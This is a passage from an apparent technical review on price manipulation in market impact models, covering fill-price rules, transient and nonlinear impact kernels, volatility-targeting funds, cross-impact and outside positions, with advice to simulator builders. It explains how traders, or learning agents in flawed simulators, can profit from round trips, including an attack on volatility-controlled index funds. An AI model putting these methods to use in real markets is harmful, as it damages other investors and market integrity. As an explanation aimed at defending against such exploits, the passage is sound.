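where $S_0$ is the starting price and $F$ can be a square root. The price now depends only on the trader's net purchases, and the order of the trades has no effect on it. A round trip costs the integral of $F(x)\,dx$ along a path that starts and ends at $x = 0$. Whatever the trader pays on the way up, it gets back on the way down. If $F$ is a square root, buying four shares gradually raises the price from 100 to 102 dollars and costs 405.33. Selling them gradually takes the price back to 100 and brings in 405.33. Any temporary cost turns this into a loss.

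Guéant drops the assumption of time independence. In Huberman and Stanzl's model, the price update depends on the order size through the same function in every period, so a single share always has the same effect. In Guéant's model with a square root, the first share bought raises the price by 1 dollar and the fourth by 27 cents. Selling the fourth share lowers the price by the same 27 cents.

The opening example applies the square root to each order and then adds up the price moves, whereas Guéant adds up the orders and then applies the curve to the total. *Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models* (Lee, 2026) shows that whether the curve is applied before or after adding also determines which models are safe when impact fades.

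Guéant's result holds only if the count of shares bought never restarts, which is easy to get wrong in a simulator. If the count returns to zero after a pause while the price stays where it is, a trader can buy one share, pause, and repeat until it holds four, raising the price by a full dollar each time. The purchases cost 408.67 dollars and leave the price at 104. Selling all four without a pause lowers the price by only 2 dollars and brings in 410.67, for a gain of 2. A trader who can spread orders over several accounts, each with its own count, can profit in the same way.

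Large orders are another difficulty, because Guéant's trader buys and sells continuously. If a simulator fills orders of several shares at the midpoint between the old and new prices, a trader can buy four shares at once for 404 dollars and sell them singly for 405.15, because that midpoint can differ from the average price along the curve. The simulator should fill each order at that average, or at the new price, which is never better for the trader.

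### How the fill price can make linear impact exploitable

The floor on fill prices matters most to someone writing a simulator, because a natural way of coding linear impact can violate it. Suppose the code fills an order of $q_n$ shares at the price before the trade plus $\kappa q_n$, and then moves the price permanently by $\theta q_n$. A round trip costs

$$\sum_n q_n\Bigl(S_0 + \theta \sum_{j<n} q_j + \kappa q_n\Bigr).$$

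The starting price $S_0$ drops out because the trades sum to zero. For the same reason $\bigl(\sum_n q_n\bigr)^2 = 0$, and expanding this square shows that the products of different trades add up to $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_n q_n^2$. The cost is therefore

$$\Bigl(\kappa - \frac{\theta}{2}\Bigr)\sum_n q_n^2 .$$

The repaired ten-step market has $\kappa = \theta = 1$, and the formula reproduces its losses of 1 dollar on one share and 45 dollars on nine. With $\kappa = \theta/2$, orders fill at the midpoint and every round trip earns the same as waiting, so the market passes Huberman and Stanzl's test with no margin.

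If $\kappa$ is below $\theta/2$, every round trip makes money, including one chosen at random. In the worst case, $\kappa$ is zero and the simulator fills each order at the last quoted price before moving the price. An agent can buy ten shares at 100 dollars, which raises the price to 110, and then sell them at 110 for a gain of 100 dollars. Doubling the order quadruples the gain. An agent needs only two trades to find this exploit, whereas under the square-root rule it had to learn to buy in small orders and sell in a large one.

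The name "temporary impact" makes the mistake more likely. A builder may take $\kappa$ to be an extra cost on top of the permanent move, and set $\theta$ to 1 and $\kappa$ to 0.3. If the code added the two, an order would fill 1.30 dollars away from the old price for each share traded, and the market would be safe. But if the code measures $\kappa$ from the price before the trade, the order fills only 30 cents away for each share traded, below the floor of 50 cents.

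Itkin and Sánchez-Betancourt prove the corresponding condition for a market with many trading periods and random price moves. When interest rates are not negative, there is no manipulation if the slope of the execution cost is at least half the slope of permanent impact. In their one-period model, interest slightly lowers the required ratio of the two slopes, because the buyer also pays interest on the extra cost of the purchase. At a rate of 1% for the period, the required ratio falls from 0.5 to about 0.498. This reduction disappears as the time between trades shrinks to zero.

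### A running example with 21 steps

Tsaknaki and colleagues use this pre-trade fill rule in the market where they trained their learning agent, but with a strongly curved permanent impact. The agent has 21 steps and must start and finish with no shares. It may trade fractions of a share, up to a limit of 15 shares per step. If it trades $v_t$ shares at step $t$, with sales negative, then

$$\text{fill price} = S_{t-1} + \kappa v_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + \theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v_t)\,|v_t|^{\delta} + \text{noise},$$

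where $\delta = 0.1$, $\theta = 0.0001$ and $\kappa = 0.0003$. With an exponent of 0.1, order size hardly matters. An order ten times as large moves the price only about 26% further.

If $\delta$ were 1, the market would be safe, because $\kappa$ is six times $\theta/2$. To show that it isn't safe with $\delta = 0.1$, Tsaknaki and colleagues consider plans that use only two speeds. The agent buys $\alpha$ shares at each of the first $n$ steps and sells equal amounts at each of the remaining $T - n$ steps, where $T = 21$. The expected profit is

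$$A(n)\,\alpha^{1+\delta} - B(n)\,\alpha^2,$$

with

$$A(n) = \frac{n\theta}{2}\left[(n+1) - (T-n-1)\Bigl(\frac{n}{T-n}\Bigr)^{\delta}\right], \qquad B(n) = \kappa\left[n + \frac{n^2}{T-n}\right].$$

The first term is the gain from moving the price permanently, and the second is the temporary cost. Since $\alpha^2$ grows faster than $\alpha^{1.1}$, very large trades lose money and there is a best size in between. Whenever $A(n)$ is positive, that size is

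$$\alpha^* = \left(\frac{(1+\delta)\,A(n)}{2B(n)}\right)^{1/(1-\delta)} .$$

There is no such formula for the best $n$, but with 21 steps one can simply try every value. These are the results around the best one:

| Purchases | Shares in each | Sales | Shares in each | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.226 | 7 | 0.451 | 0.000525 |
| 17 | 0.218 | 4 | 0.926 | 0.001040 |
| 18 | 0.184 | 3 | 1.101 | 0.001042 |
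| 19 | 0.134 | 2 | 1.272 | 0.000877 |
| 20 | 0.070 | 1 | 1.406 | 0.000509 |

The best two-speed plan makes 18 purchases of about 0.184 shares and 3 sales of about 1.10, for an expected profit of about 0.00104. The purchases raise the price by 0.00152 in total, and the sales lower it by only 0.00030. The agent buys 3.30 shares at an average of 0.00077 above the starting price and sells them at an average of 0.00109 above it. Selling everything in one order would lower the price even less, but the temporary cost of that order would halve the profit.

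The profit is small partly because the horizon is short. With 42 steps, the best two-speed plan earns about 0.0084, eight times as much. The profit also depends on the exponent. With 21 steps, an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the other numbers unchanged, the best two-speed plan earns only about 0.00006. Plans that vary their speed more freely can earn more, but finding the best one is harder because there are many local optima, and Tsaknaki and colleagues search for it numerically.

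This market also violates the floor on fill prices, but only for orders below about 0.137 shares. These orders fill less than halfway towards the new price, so an agent can make money by buying a tiny amount and selling it straight back. The most it can earn from one such pair of trades is about 0.0000024. The best two-speed plan uses only larger orders, so correcting the fill price of small orders would leave its profit of 0.00104 unchanged. Neither a charge on trading nor a speed limit would straighten the curve that produces this profit.

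## Fading effects: where the curvature may sit

Most of the price movement from a real trade fades. If all of it faded, the lasting impact would be zero for every order size. Zero counts as linear, so Huberman and Stanzl's theorem would not constrain the market. A trader could still profit by pushing the price and trading back before the effect had gone.

The evidence on what fading impact looks like is fairly good. *Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact* (Curato, Gatheral and Lillo, 2014) cites a study of New York Stock Exchange shares in which a trade's immediate impact grew as the square root of its size for small trades, and even more slowly for large ones. It also cites evidence from the Paris exchange that impact fades as a power law in the time since the trade, steeply at first and then more slowly. With an exponent of 0.5, the impact after four minutes is half what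 it was after one minute, and after sixteen minutes it is a quarter.

### A model with a curve and a memory

The usual way to combine these facts is to pass each trade through a curve and then let the result fade. Suppose a trader buys at a rate of $v(t)$ shares per minute, with sales negative. The price is then

$$S(t) = S_0 + \int_0^t f(v(s))\,G(t-s)\,ds + \text{noise}.$$

The function $f(v)$ gives the immediate price impact of trading at rate $v$, and the *decay kernel* $G(t)$ gives the strength of that impact after time $t$. In the power-law version, $f(v) = \mathrm{sign}(v)|v|^{\delta}$ and $G(t) = t^{-\gamma}$. Impact is linear when $\delta = 1$ and follows a square root when $\delta = 0.5$.

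The expected cost of a trading plan, compared with trading everything at the starting price, is

$$C = \int_0^T v(t) \int_0^t f(v(s))\,G(t-s)\,ds\,dt .$$

A round trip with a negative $C$ is a price manipulation.

### When linear impact fades safely

Suppose first that $f$ is linear and the trader places separate orders $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_N$ at times $t_1, \dots, t_N$. If each order fills halfway between the old price and the new one, the expected cost is

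$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \xi_i\,\xi_j\,G(|t_i - t_j|).$$

A kernel is *positive definite* if this sum is never negative, whatever the orders and times. Alfonsi, Klöck and Schied (2013) prove in *Multivariate transient price impact and matrix-valued positive definite functions* that no plan has a negative expected cost if and only if the kernel is positive definite. This covers both round trips and plans that end with a different holding.

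A simulator can easily break it. Suppose each share traded moves the price by 1 dollar, and the code keeps that effect in full for one step and deletes it at the next. Starting from a price of 100 dollars, a trader buys one share at 100.50, which takes the price to 101. One step later, the trader sells two shares at an average of 100, which takes the price to 99. At the third step, the code deletes the effect of the first purchase, so the price drops to 98 and the trader buys a share back at 98.50. The trader has paid 199 dollars and received 200, a profit of one dollar. If half of each effect had remained after one step and none after two, the same trades would have lost a dollar.

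The safe version fades in a straight line, while the unsafe one holds steady and then drops. Schied (2010) notes in *Aspects of market impact modeling and optimal trade execution* that mathematicians have known since the early twentieth century that a kernel is positive definite if it is non-negative, never rises, isn't constant and is convex, meaning that the fading never speeds up.

### Selling in order to buy more cheaply

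Under some positive definite kernels, a trader can still cut the cost of a purchase by selling partway through. Schied's example is $G(t) = 1/(1+t^2)$, which starts out flat. Suppose a trader has to buy nine shares in three orders, half a minute apart. After half a minute 80% of an order's effect remains, and after a minute 50%. If the trader only buys, it does best to buy 4.5 shares at the start and 4.5 at the end, which costs 30.38 dollars more than nine shares at the starting price. If it buys six, sells three and buys six again, the extra cost is 29.70 dollars.

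The sale helps because the effect of the first purchase has barely begun to fade. The trader sells three shares at a price it has just raised, and the sale lowers the price it pays for the last purchase. No round trip makes money in this market, so the market passes Huberman and Stanzl's test. But an agent with a genuine buy order to fill still has a reason to sell partway through.

Aurélien Alfonsi, Alexander Schied and Alla Slynko named this *transaction-triggered price manipulation*. It occurs when a trader can lower the expected cost of a purchase by selling along the way, or the expected cost of a sale by buying along the way. Their paper *Order book resilience, price manipulation, and the positive portfolio problem* proves that, under linear impact, a market excludes both this behaviour and ordinary manipulation only if the effect of a trade decays as a convex function that never rises.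 With the convex kernel $1/(1+t)^2$, the cheapest way to buy the nine shares is about 3.4, then 2.2, then 3.4.

The two kernels look alike on a graph but behave very differently in Schied's calculations. Under $1/(1+t^2)$, when the trading period has 10 intervals, the best plan is to trade in one direction only. With 25 intervals, the best plan alternates between buying and selling, and with 120, its orders are roughly 100,000 times as large as with 10. A designer who tests such a market with a few widely spaced trades would miss the problem.

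In a market with several shares, convexity isn't quite enough to rule out these oscillations. The kernel is then a matrix that also includes the effect of trades in one share on the price of another. Alfonsi and colleagues rule the oscillations out when the matrices for different times also commute, meaning that they can be multiplied in any order with the same result.

### Gatheral's conditions for curved impact

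In a 2010 paper, Jim Gatheral showed that if impact fades exponentially, losing the same fraction every minute, any nonlinear $f$ allows price manipulation. Schied and Slynko extended this to every bounded continuous kernel.

The reason is that a trader can act faster than the impact fades. If the impact takes an hour to halve and a round trip takes a few seconds, it is effectively permanent while the trader is active. The trader can then buy slowly and sell fast, which is the plan that works against permanent square-root impact.

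Power-law decay doesn't have this weakness, because $t^{-\gamma}$ grows without limit as $t$ approaches zero. However short the round trip, part of each effect fades during it. Gatheral looked at what happens when a trader buys at a low rate $r$ for one minute and then sells everything at a rate of 1 share per minute, which takes $r$ minutes. For small $r$, the trader gains about

$$\frac{r^{1+\delta}}{2-\gamma}$$

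from having pushed the price up, and loses about

$$\frac{r^{2-\gamma}}{(1-\gamma)(2-\gamma)}$$

because the fast sale pushes it down. As $r$ shrinks, the term with the smaller exponent wins. The plan is therefore profitable at low enough rates whenever $1+\delta < 2-\gamma$, and to be safe a market needs

$$\gamma + \delta \ge 1 .$$

For example, suppose price impact is proportional to the square root of the trading rate, and a trader buys one share over ten minutes, then sells it over one minute. If $\gamma = 0.25$, the trader gains about 10 cents. If $\gamma = 0.5$, the trader loses 1.04 dollars, because more of the price rise from the slow buying has faded by the time of the sale.

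Curato and colleagues also list a requirement from Gatheral's paper that $\gamma$ be at least about 0.415. Lee points out that Gatheral derived this number for a different $f$, one that becomes infinite at a maximum trading rate, so it isn't a general condition on power laws.

The values that researchers estimated from real markets, such as $\delta = 0.5$ with $\gamma = 0.5$, lie on the boundary of the allowed region. According to Schied, Gatheral conjectured that $\gamma + \delta \ge 1$ was also sufficient. If so, the two observed facts could have coexisted in this model without giving anyone a free profit.

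### Negative costs inside the allowed region

Curato and colleagues tested this by computer, with Gatheral as one of the authors. They looked for the cheapest way to buy an amount equal to a tenth of the market's volume over a period divided into 100 intervals, and started the search from 1,000 random plans. These are the expected costs they found with $\gamma = 0.45$:

| Size exponent $\delta$ | Buying at a steady rate | Best plan found, purchases only | Best plan found, sales allowed |
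|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.0117 | 0.0115 | 0.0115 |
| 0.75 | 0.0209 | 0.0169 | 0.0132 |
| 0.60 | 0.0295 | 0.0201 | 0.0047 |
| 0.55 | 0.0331 | 0.0212 | −0.0029 |

With linear impact, the trader can gain almost nothing from timing its trades. As impact becomes more curved, the trader saves more by selling some shares during the purchase, and at $\delta = 0.55$ the purchase has a negative total cost. That point satisfies Gatheral's condition. The trader can make a profitable round trip by waiting until the purchase's effect on the price has faded, then selling the shares using the same plan with buys and sells swapped, which also has a negative cost.

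The best plans consisted of short, intense bursts of buying separated by long periods of slow selling. The search may not have found the cheapest plan, because very many local optima had similar costs but quite different timing. Still, one negative cost is enough to refute the conjecture. Finer intervals made the problem worse, and with 150 intervals negative costs also appeared at $\gamma = 0.5$.

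Transaction-triggered manipulation can occur with only two intervals. At $\gamma = \delta = 0.5$, selling a little in the first half of the period makes the whole purchase about 6.5% cheaper than the best plan that only buys. The kernel $t^{-\gamma}$ is convex, so convex decay no longer prevents this manipulation once impact is nonlinear.

Curato and colleagues concluded that the purely concave model was misspecified. They could remove the negative costs by adding a trading charge or by making impact convex at high trading rates, but they found no fully satisfactory model that fitted the data.

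### Why a curve before the memory always fails

Lee settled the power-law case in September 2026, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help develop the proofs. If $f$ acts on the trading rate before the decay is applied, a market with power-law decay is free of manipulation only when $f(v) = \lambda v$ with $\lambda \ge 0$. Every point in Gatheral's allowed region is therefore exploitable except those on the line $\delta = 1$. More generally, for any decay kernel that isn't zero everywhere and has a finite integral over the trading period, preventing manipulation requires a linear $f$ and a kernel that is safe for linear impact.

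The proof builds a profitable round trip for any curved $f$. Suppose impact follows a square root and $\gamma = 0.5$.

1. The trader buys at 1 share per minute for 48 seconds and then sells at 4 shares per minute for 12 seconds. It has bought and sold 0.8 of a share, so its holding is back to where it began. The purchases pushed the price up with strength 1 for four fifths of the minute, and the sales pushed it down with strength 2 for one fifth. The average push is $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ upwards.

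2. The trader speeds up the cycle while keeping the same two rates, so that it completes a thousand cycles in the minute. It never holds more than a thousandth of a share, and within each cycle it buys and sells at nearly the same price. As the cycles get shorter, the cost of this *pump* approaches zero. The average push is still 0.4, and by the end of the minute it has raised the price by about 0.80 dollars.

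3. The trader adds a brief purchase just before the pump starts and an equally large sale just after it stops. The sale collects the higher price. These two trades move the price as well, but their own impact per share shrinks as they become briefer, while the gain per share stays near 0.80 dollars.

The trader must choose the two brief trades first and then make the cycles short enough that the pump costs less than those trades earn. The plan then has a finite number of trades at ordinary rates. A speed limit doesn't prevent this plan, because a square root is curved at low rates too.

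For any other nonlinear $f$, the trader needs a buying rate and a selling rate whose effects on the price don't cancel when the trader buys and sells the same number of shares. Such a pair always exists if $f(0) = 0$. If the effects cancelled for every pair, each share would move the price by the same amount at every rate, and $f$ would be linear.

The pump also explains the odd plans that Curato and colleagues found. Their trader wanted to buy, so it ran the cycle in reverse. Slow selling pushed the price down much more per share than short bursts of buying pushed it up.

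Earlier proofs fit a round trip into so short a time that nothing faded, which doesn't work against a power law. Lee's pump relies only on trades that leave a net push but no net holding, but it needs more complicated plans than Gatheral considered. For concave power laws, Lee shows that a single block of buying at one rate and a single block of selling at another can profit only when $\gamma + \delta < 1$, so the conjecture would have been right if traders were limited to such plans.

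### Applying the curve after the memory

A model can also combine the same two facts the other way round. Like Guéant's model, it adds up the trades first and curves the total, but it lets each trade fade:

$$S(t) = S_0 + h\!\left(\int_0^t G(t-s)\,v(s)\,ds\right) + \text{noise}.$$

The integral is the *pressure* that past trades still exert, measured in shares, and $h$ turns pressure into a price change. The idea comes from the order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell. A purchase uses up the cheapest offers and leaves a gap that gradually refills, and the price depends on the gap's current size.

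*Optimal trade execution and absence of price manipulations in limit order book* (Alfonsi and Schied, 2010) proved that a model of this kind has no price manipulation under general conditions on the shape of the order book. In the model, pressure fades exponentially and impact can be nonlinear, a combination that Gatheral had found to be exploitable. *Exponential Resilience and Decay of Market Impact* (Gatheral, Schied and Slynko, 2011) discussed the two results together.

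With exponential fading, the reason is simple. Let $E$ be the pressure and let

$$F(E) = \int_0^E h(x)\,dx .$$

If $h$ never decreases and $h(0) = 0$, then $F$ is zero at $E = 0$ and never falls as $E$ moves away from zero in either direction. A trade that moves the pressure from $E_0$ to $E_1$ costs $F(E_1) - F(E_0)$ beyond the value of the shares at the starting price. Between trades the pressure drifts towards zero, so $F$ falls or stays the same. The trader gets nothing for this fall, so it can never recover more than it has paid in.

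The two kinds of model can be impossible to tell apart by observing only isolated orders. Suppose one simulator takes the square root of each order's size and shrinks the result by 5% per step. Another adds up the order sizes, shrinks the total by 9.75% per step, and takes the square root of what is left. In both, an order of $n$ shares in a quiet market moves the price by $\sqrt{n}$ dollars and fills at an average price two thirds of the way from the old price to the new one. After one step, 95% of the effect remains in both, because the square root of 0.9025 is 0.95, and the two also match at every later step.

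The difference appears in the nine-share trade, where an agent buys one share at each of nine steps, starting from a price of 100 dollars, and sells all nine at the tenth.

| | Cost of nine purchases | Received for the sale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of each order, then fading | 936.49 | 945.23 | gain of 8.73 |
| Fading total, then square root | 915.85 | 904.57 | loss of 11.28 |

Curving the total removes the ten-step market's exploit, which remains if each order is curved separately, because splitting an order no longer moves the price further. If the effect of an order faded by 10% per step instead of 5%, the nine-share trade would lose 25 cents in the simulator that curves each order. But faster fading would be weak protection, since a later version with shorter steps would have less fading per step and make the trade profitable again.

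A builder can't decide which form to use from measurements of the square-root law alone. *Three models of market impact* (Gatheral, 2016) lists both the model that applies the curve to each trade and Alfonsi and Schied's model as compatible with the law. Applying the curve to each trade may be more natural to code, because it copies the two measurements one after the other. The 21-step market of Tsaknaki and colleagues also applies its curve to each trade separately, though impact in that market is permanent.

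### Which memories are safe under any curve

Lee also worked out which kernels make the second form safe. No plan has a negative expected cost, for any continuous response $h$ that never decreases and has $h(0) = 0$, exactly when the kernel is *completely positive*. This means that for every $a > 0$, the functions $r$ and $s$ that solve

$$r + a\,G * r = a\,G, \qquad s + a\,G * s = 1$$

are never negative. Here $G * s$ is the pressure at each moment from trading at the rate $s$.

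Both equations describe a trader that reacts to its own pressure. In the equation for $s$, the trader starts buying at a rate of 1 and slows down in proportion to the pressure it has built up. If $s$ stays non-negative, the trader never switches to selling. In the equation for $r$, the trader makes a single purchase and then sells in proportion to the pressure that remains. If $r$ stays non-negative, these sales never push the pressure below zero.

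To see why the condition is necessary, suppose $s$ becomes negative. The pressure is $(1-s)/a$, so it is above $1/a$ exactly when the trader is selling. Suppose also that the response leaves the price unchanged at pressures up to $1/a$ and raises it at higher pressures. The trader then buys only at the original price and sells only at a higher one. If impact eventually fades to nothing, the trader can complete the round trip by waiting and then trading away any remaining position so slowly that this costs almost nothing.

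Exponential decay and power-law decay with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 both pass the test. Lee's theorem therefore allows a single model to combine square-root impact with power-law fading, provided the square root is applied last. Adding a permanent part to the memory doesn't make round trips profitable. Guéant's model is the special case in which no impact fades.

Positive definiteness isn't enough here. The kernel $2e^{-t} - e^{-2t}$, which is flat at the start, is safe with linear impact, but some increasing response makes it exploitable. Complete positivity makes a kernel safe with every increasing response, which is useful to a designer who expects to re-estimate the response later. A kernel that fails this test may still be safe with one particular response. Putting one curve before the memory and another after it doesn't help, since a model that is safe for every $h$ must still have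 a linear $f$.

### When the market's sensitivity changes

These results assume that the market's sensitivity to trades stays constant. If sensitivity falls over time, permanent linear impact can become exploitable, and fading doesn't always prevent this. Suppose each share moves the price by 4 dollars in the morning and by 1 dollar in the afternoon, and that 80% of a morning trade's effect survives until the afternoon. Each order fills midway between the prices just before and just after it. A trader buys one share at 102 dollars, which moves the price from 100 to 104. By the afternoon the price has faded to 103.20, and the trader sells at 102.70 for a gain of 70 cents.

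*Convex Modeling of Price Cross-Impact over Time* (2026) warns of such round trips in models with fading impact and changing liquidity. Its own cost formula avoids them by using the geometric mean of the two sensitivities to calculate an earlier trade's effect on a later one. In the example, the mean is 2 dollars, so 1.60 dollars of the morning's effect remains, and the trader sells at 101.10 for a loss of 90 cents.

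Lee gives an exact condition for models with a single fading total and a curve applied last. If $b(t)$ is the pressure that each share adds at time $t$ and $\rho(t)$ is the rate at which pressure fades, round trips are safe under every non-decreasing response exactly when

$$\rho(t) \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad b'(t) + \rho(t)\,b(t) \ge 0 .$$

The market's sensitivity may fall during the day, but not by a larger percentage than old pressure fades over the same time. In the example, sensitivity falls by 75% while old pressure fades by only 20%. Even with the curve in the right place, a builder who replays a realistic daily pattern of liquidity has to check this condition at every point of the day.

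## When the impact condition holds and harm still pays

An impact model can meet every condition so far and still rest on narrow assumptions: one trader's orders move the price, everyone else's orders average out to zero, and the only profit counted is the cash from that trader's own purchases and sales. In a real market, or a detailed simulation of one, an agent can often profit from a price movement in other ways.

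### Rules that turn prices into orders

Many investors trade because they follow a fixed rule. When prices swing, a broker may demand more collateral, and clients who can't supply it have to sell. Some funds hold fewer shares after a volatile period and more after a calm one. *Dynamic Arbitrage from Price-Based Risk Constraints* (Nicolai and Risteska, 2025) shows that such rules can make a safe market exploitable, because a trader who moves today's price also changes the orders that other investors must place tomorrow.

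Their smallest example has two dates and a linear, purely temporary price impact. Each share of net buying raises that date's price by 1 dollar, and the next date starts again from 100. A trader who buys one share at 101 and sells it at 99 loses 2 dollars, and every other round trip also loses money. Now add a fund whose rule makes it buy three shares at the second date for every share the trader buys at the first. The trader buys one share at 101. At the second date, the fund buys three shares while the trader sells one, so net buying is two shares and the trader sells at 102, gaining 1 dollar. If the fund buys $k$ shares for each of the trader's $q$, the trader's profit is $(k-2)q^2$ dollars, so the market is safe only when $k$ is at most 2.

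The general condition puts the fund's response inside the impact model. Let the vector $u$ hold the trader's orders at each date and $v$ the forced orders. Prices respond to the total, $q = u + v$, through an impact matrix $A$. For small trades the forced orders are roughly $v = -Kq$. The matrix $K$ multiplies together four effects: orders on prices, prices on measured risk, measured risk on the requirement, and the requirement on what the constrained investors hold. Solving for $q$ gives the price effect of the trader's orders once everyone has reacted:

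$$\tilde{A} = A\,(1+K)^{-1}.$$

The market passes if $u^{\top}\tilde{A}\,u \ge 0$ for every $u$ that adds up to zero. Huberman and Stanzl's test is the same inequality with $A$ in place of $\tilde{A}$. Because the formula is an approximation, a pass applies only to small trades near the starting point. But if the market fails, Nicolai and Risteska prove that some small round trip also makes money in the exact model.

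They apply the test to volatility-controlled indices, which banks and insurers build into retail investment products. The share of the index held in stocks equals a target volatility divided by the volatility of recent returns, often over the last 20 days. An attacker can buy heavily one day and sell the next. The price ends roughly where it started, but the window now contains a large rise and a large fall, which both increase measured volatility. Funds that track the index must sell, and the attacker buys from them at a depressed price. When those two days drop out of the window, the funds must buy again, and the attacker sells to them.

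Calm markets are the most vulnerable. If volatility halves, the funds' holdings become eight times as sensitive to a given change in measured variance.

Since the forced trades grow with the amount of money following the rule, the test also gives a maximum safe amount. Nicolai and Risteska simulated 400 market states over a horizon of 126 trading days. For an index on a single asset, every state passed only if the linked holdings were at most 0.165 of an average day's trading volume. At one day's volume, 66.8% of the states failed, and at two days' volume, 94.5% did. For a stock fund with $600 billion in assets and $5 billion in daily trading, that limit is $825 million, or 0.14% of the fund. The limit shrinks in less liquid markets and, for this index, over longer horizons. These figures come from an impact model and simulated prices, so they show that the trade would pay under those assumptions,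 not that anyone has made it.

One repair is to cap the money that follows a rule, and another is to delay and smooth the rule's response. Without a delay, a fund's own trades can feed back into the measure that determines them, and a tiny price change may then require an enormous trade. But the simulated index already had a one-day delay, so a delay alone isn't enough. Nicolai and Risteska also cite a 2026 paper by Nicolai that suggests keeping the requirement constant across ranges of measured risk and limiting how much of a short-term change in risk the rule passes on. According to that paper, when constraints bind and feedback is strong, no rule that responds to risk through prices can both prevent manipulation and keep liquidity continuous.

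A builder can create the same problem by adding scripted traders to a simulated market. A bot that sells whenever the price falls 5% follows a price-based rule, and a builder who tests the impact formula without the bot won't learn whether an agent can profit from triggering those sales.

### Trades that move another asset's price

Schneider and Lillo (2017), in *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage*, extend Huberman and Stanzl's condition for several shares to impact that fades, provided it starts at a finite level and never grows. Cross-impact, the effect of trades in one share on the price of another, must then be linear and symmetric (equally strong in both directions). Otherwise a trader can profit by buying share A while selling share B, then buying back B, then selling A.

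Symmetry doesn't limit the size of cross-impact, which needs a condition of its own. Let $\eta_{aa}$ and $\eta_{bb}$ be the price moves per share that A and B cause in themselves, and $\eta_{ab}$ the move that each causes in the other. If all these effects fade at the same speed, a market without manipulation needs

$$\eta_{ab} \le \sqrt{\eta_{aa}\,\eta_{bb}} .$$

For example, suppose shares A and B both cost 100 dollars. Buying one share temporarily raises its own price by 1 dollar and the other's by 1.20, and selling one lowers them by the same amounts. A trader buys one A and sells one B at the same time. The purchase of A raises A's price by 1 dollar, but the sale of B lowers it by 1.20, so the trader buys A at 99.80 and similarly sells B at 100.20. When the trader reverses both trades, A sells at 100.20 and B is bought back at 99.80, for a total gain of 80 cents. Trading either share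 alone would have lost money.

Even a symmetric model that stays within this limit can fail if cross-impact fades at the wrong speed. For impact that fades exponentially, Schneider and Lillo quote a sufficient condition from Alfonsi and colleagues. Under this condition, if each share's own impact has strength 1 and fades at rate 1, symmetric cross-impact of strength 0.5 is safe when it fades at any rate between 1 and 2.

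Schneider and Lillo tested the symmetry condition on 33 Italian government bonds over 194 trading days. Depending on the estimation method, between 11.0% and 16.3% of the 528 pairs were asymmetric at the 5% significance level, compared with about 5% expected by chance. But the spread between buying and selling prices made the asymmetry unprofitable to exploit. For the six pairs with the most consistent violations, a fast three-trade version of the plan would have earned about a ten-thousandth of what it cost in spreads. Stretching the plan over 100 trades raised this to about half a percent.

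A simulator fitted to such data but built without a spread would lose the protection the spread provides. The builder can restore symmetry by averaging the two cross-impact estimates for each pair of assets. The builder should then check how large cross-impact is and how it fades across all the assets together, because a trader may need to trade three or more of them to make a profit.

### Profits held outside the market

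A trader may be happy to lose money on a round trip if it owns something else whose value depends on the price. In the repaired ten-step market, where each share traded moves the price by a dollar, buying $m$ shares one at a time and selling them together loses $m(m+1)/2$ dollars. Give the agent $k$ contracts that each pay 1 dollar for every dollar by which the price exceeds 100 just before the sale. Its total profit is then

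$$km - \frac{m(m+1)}{2}.$$

With nine contracts, the nine-share trade loses 45 dollars on the shares and earns 81 on the contracts. Two contracts are enough to make a one-share trade profitable, because it loses 1 dollar on the share and earns 2 on the contracts.

The Securities and Exchange Board of India, the country's market regulator, described such a trade in an interim order in July 2025. According to the order, the American trading firm Jane Street bought about 43.7 billion rupees' worth of Indian bank shares and futures on the morning of 17 January 2024, which pushed up an index of bank stocks. Meanwhile, it built a much larger position in options that would gain if the index fell. It sold the shares and futures later that day. The regulator calculated that the firm lost about 616 million rupees (7 million dollars) on the shares and futures and made 7.35 billion rupees (88 million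 dollars) on the options. Jane Street denied manipulating the market and appealed. Whatever the firm intended, a test based only on its share and futures trades would have shown a loss.

Loans can have the same effect. If a lender values collateral at the current market price, a borrower can push up the price, borrow more than the collateral will be worth once the price falls back, and keep the money.

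Limiting outside positions can remove the gain from pushing the price. In the ten-step market, an agent with a single contract can at best break even this way. Settling contracts on an average price also helps, but it works poorly when impact is permanent. If the two contracts paid out on the average price over the ten steps, the agent could buy one share at the first step and sell it at the last. This would raise the average by 90 cents, and the agent would still gain 80 cents, compared with 1 dollar without averaging. Averaging gives better protection when impact fades, because the agent must keep paying to hold the price up.

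### When several traders plan around each other

In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, predatory traders profit from someone else's forced sale. A seller that can anticipate this will change its plan, and the predator will respond by changing its own. A *market impact game* models this interaction. Each trader must buy or sell a given amount by a deadline, and every order moves the price for everyone. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of plans in which no trader can cut its expected cost by changing only its own plan.

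In *A market impact game under transient price impact*, Schied and Zhang (2013) found that two traders have exactly one equilibrium if price impact is linear and fades in a way that rules out manipulation by either trader alone, and they gave a formula for that equilibrium. The table applies the formula to a small case in which each trader must buy or sell 100 shares in three orders. Each share moves the price by 1 cent, and 90% of that effect remains at the next order. Each order fills at the midpoint between the old and new prices, and a coin toss decides who goes first.

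| Situation | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seller alone | sell 47.6 | sell 4.8 | sell 47.6 |
| A seller facing a buyer | sell 80.4 | buy 78.4 | sell 98.0 |
| The same, with a charge | sell 8.3 | sell 8.3 | sell 83.3 |
| Two sellers | sell 99.5 | buy 58.6 | sell 59.1 |
| The same, with a charge | sell 73.5 | sell 12.2 | sell 14.3 |

A seller trading alone never buys. When it faces a buyer, the two pass most of the shares over, back, and over again, trading about 257 shares to transfer 100. Two sellers both sell, both buy back, and both sell again, which makes the price swing. Neither trader is manipulating the price in Huberman and Stanzl's sense, since each has a genuine order to complete. Schied and Zhang explain the extra trades as protection against predatory trading.

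A similar pattern appeared in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Schied and Zhang quote the regulators' report, which found that high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 futures contracts in 14 seconds, about 49% of all trading, while buying only about 200 more than they sold. The resemblance suggests, but doesn't prove, that those traders were playing the equilibrium of this model.

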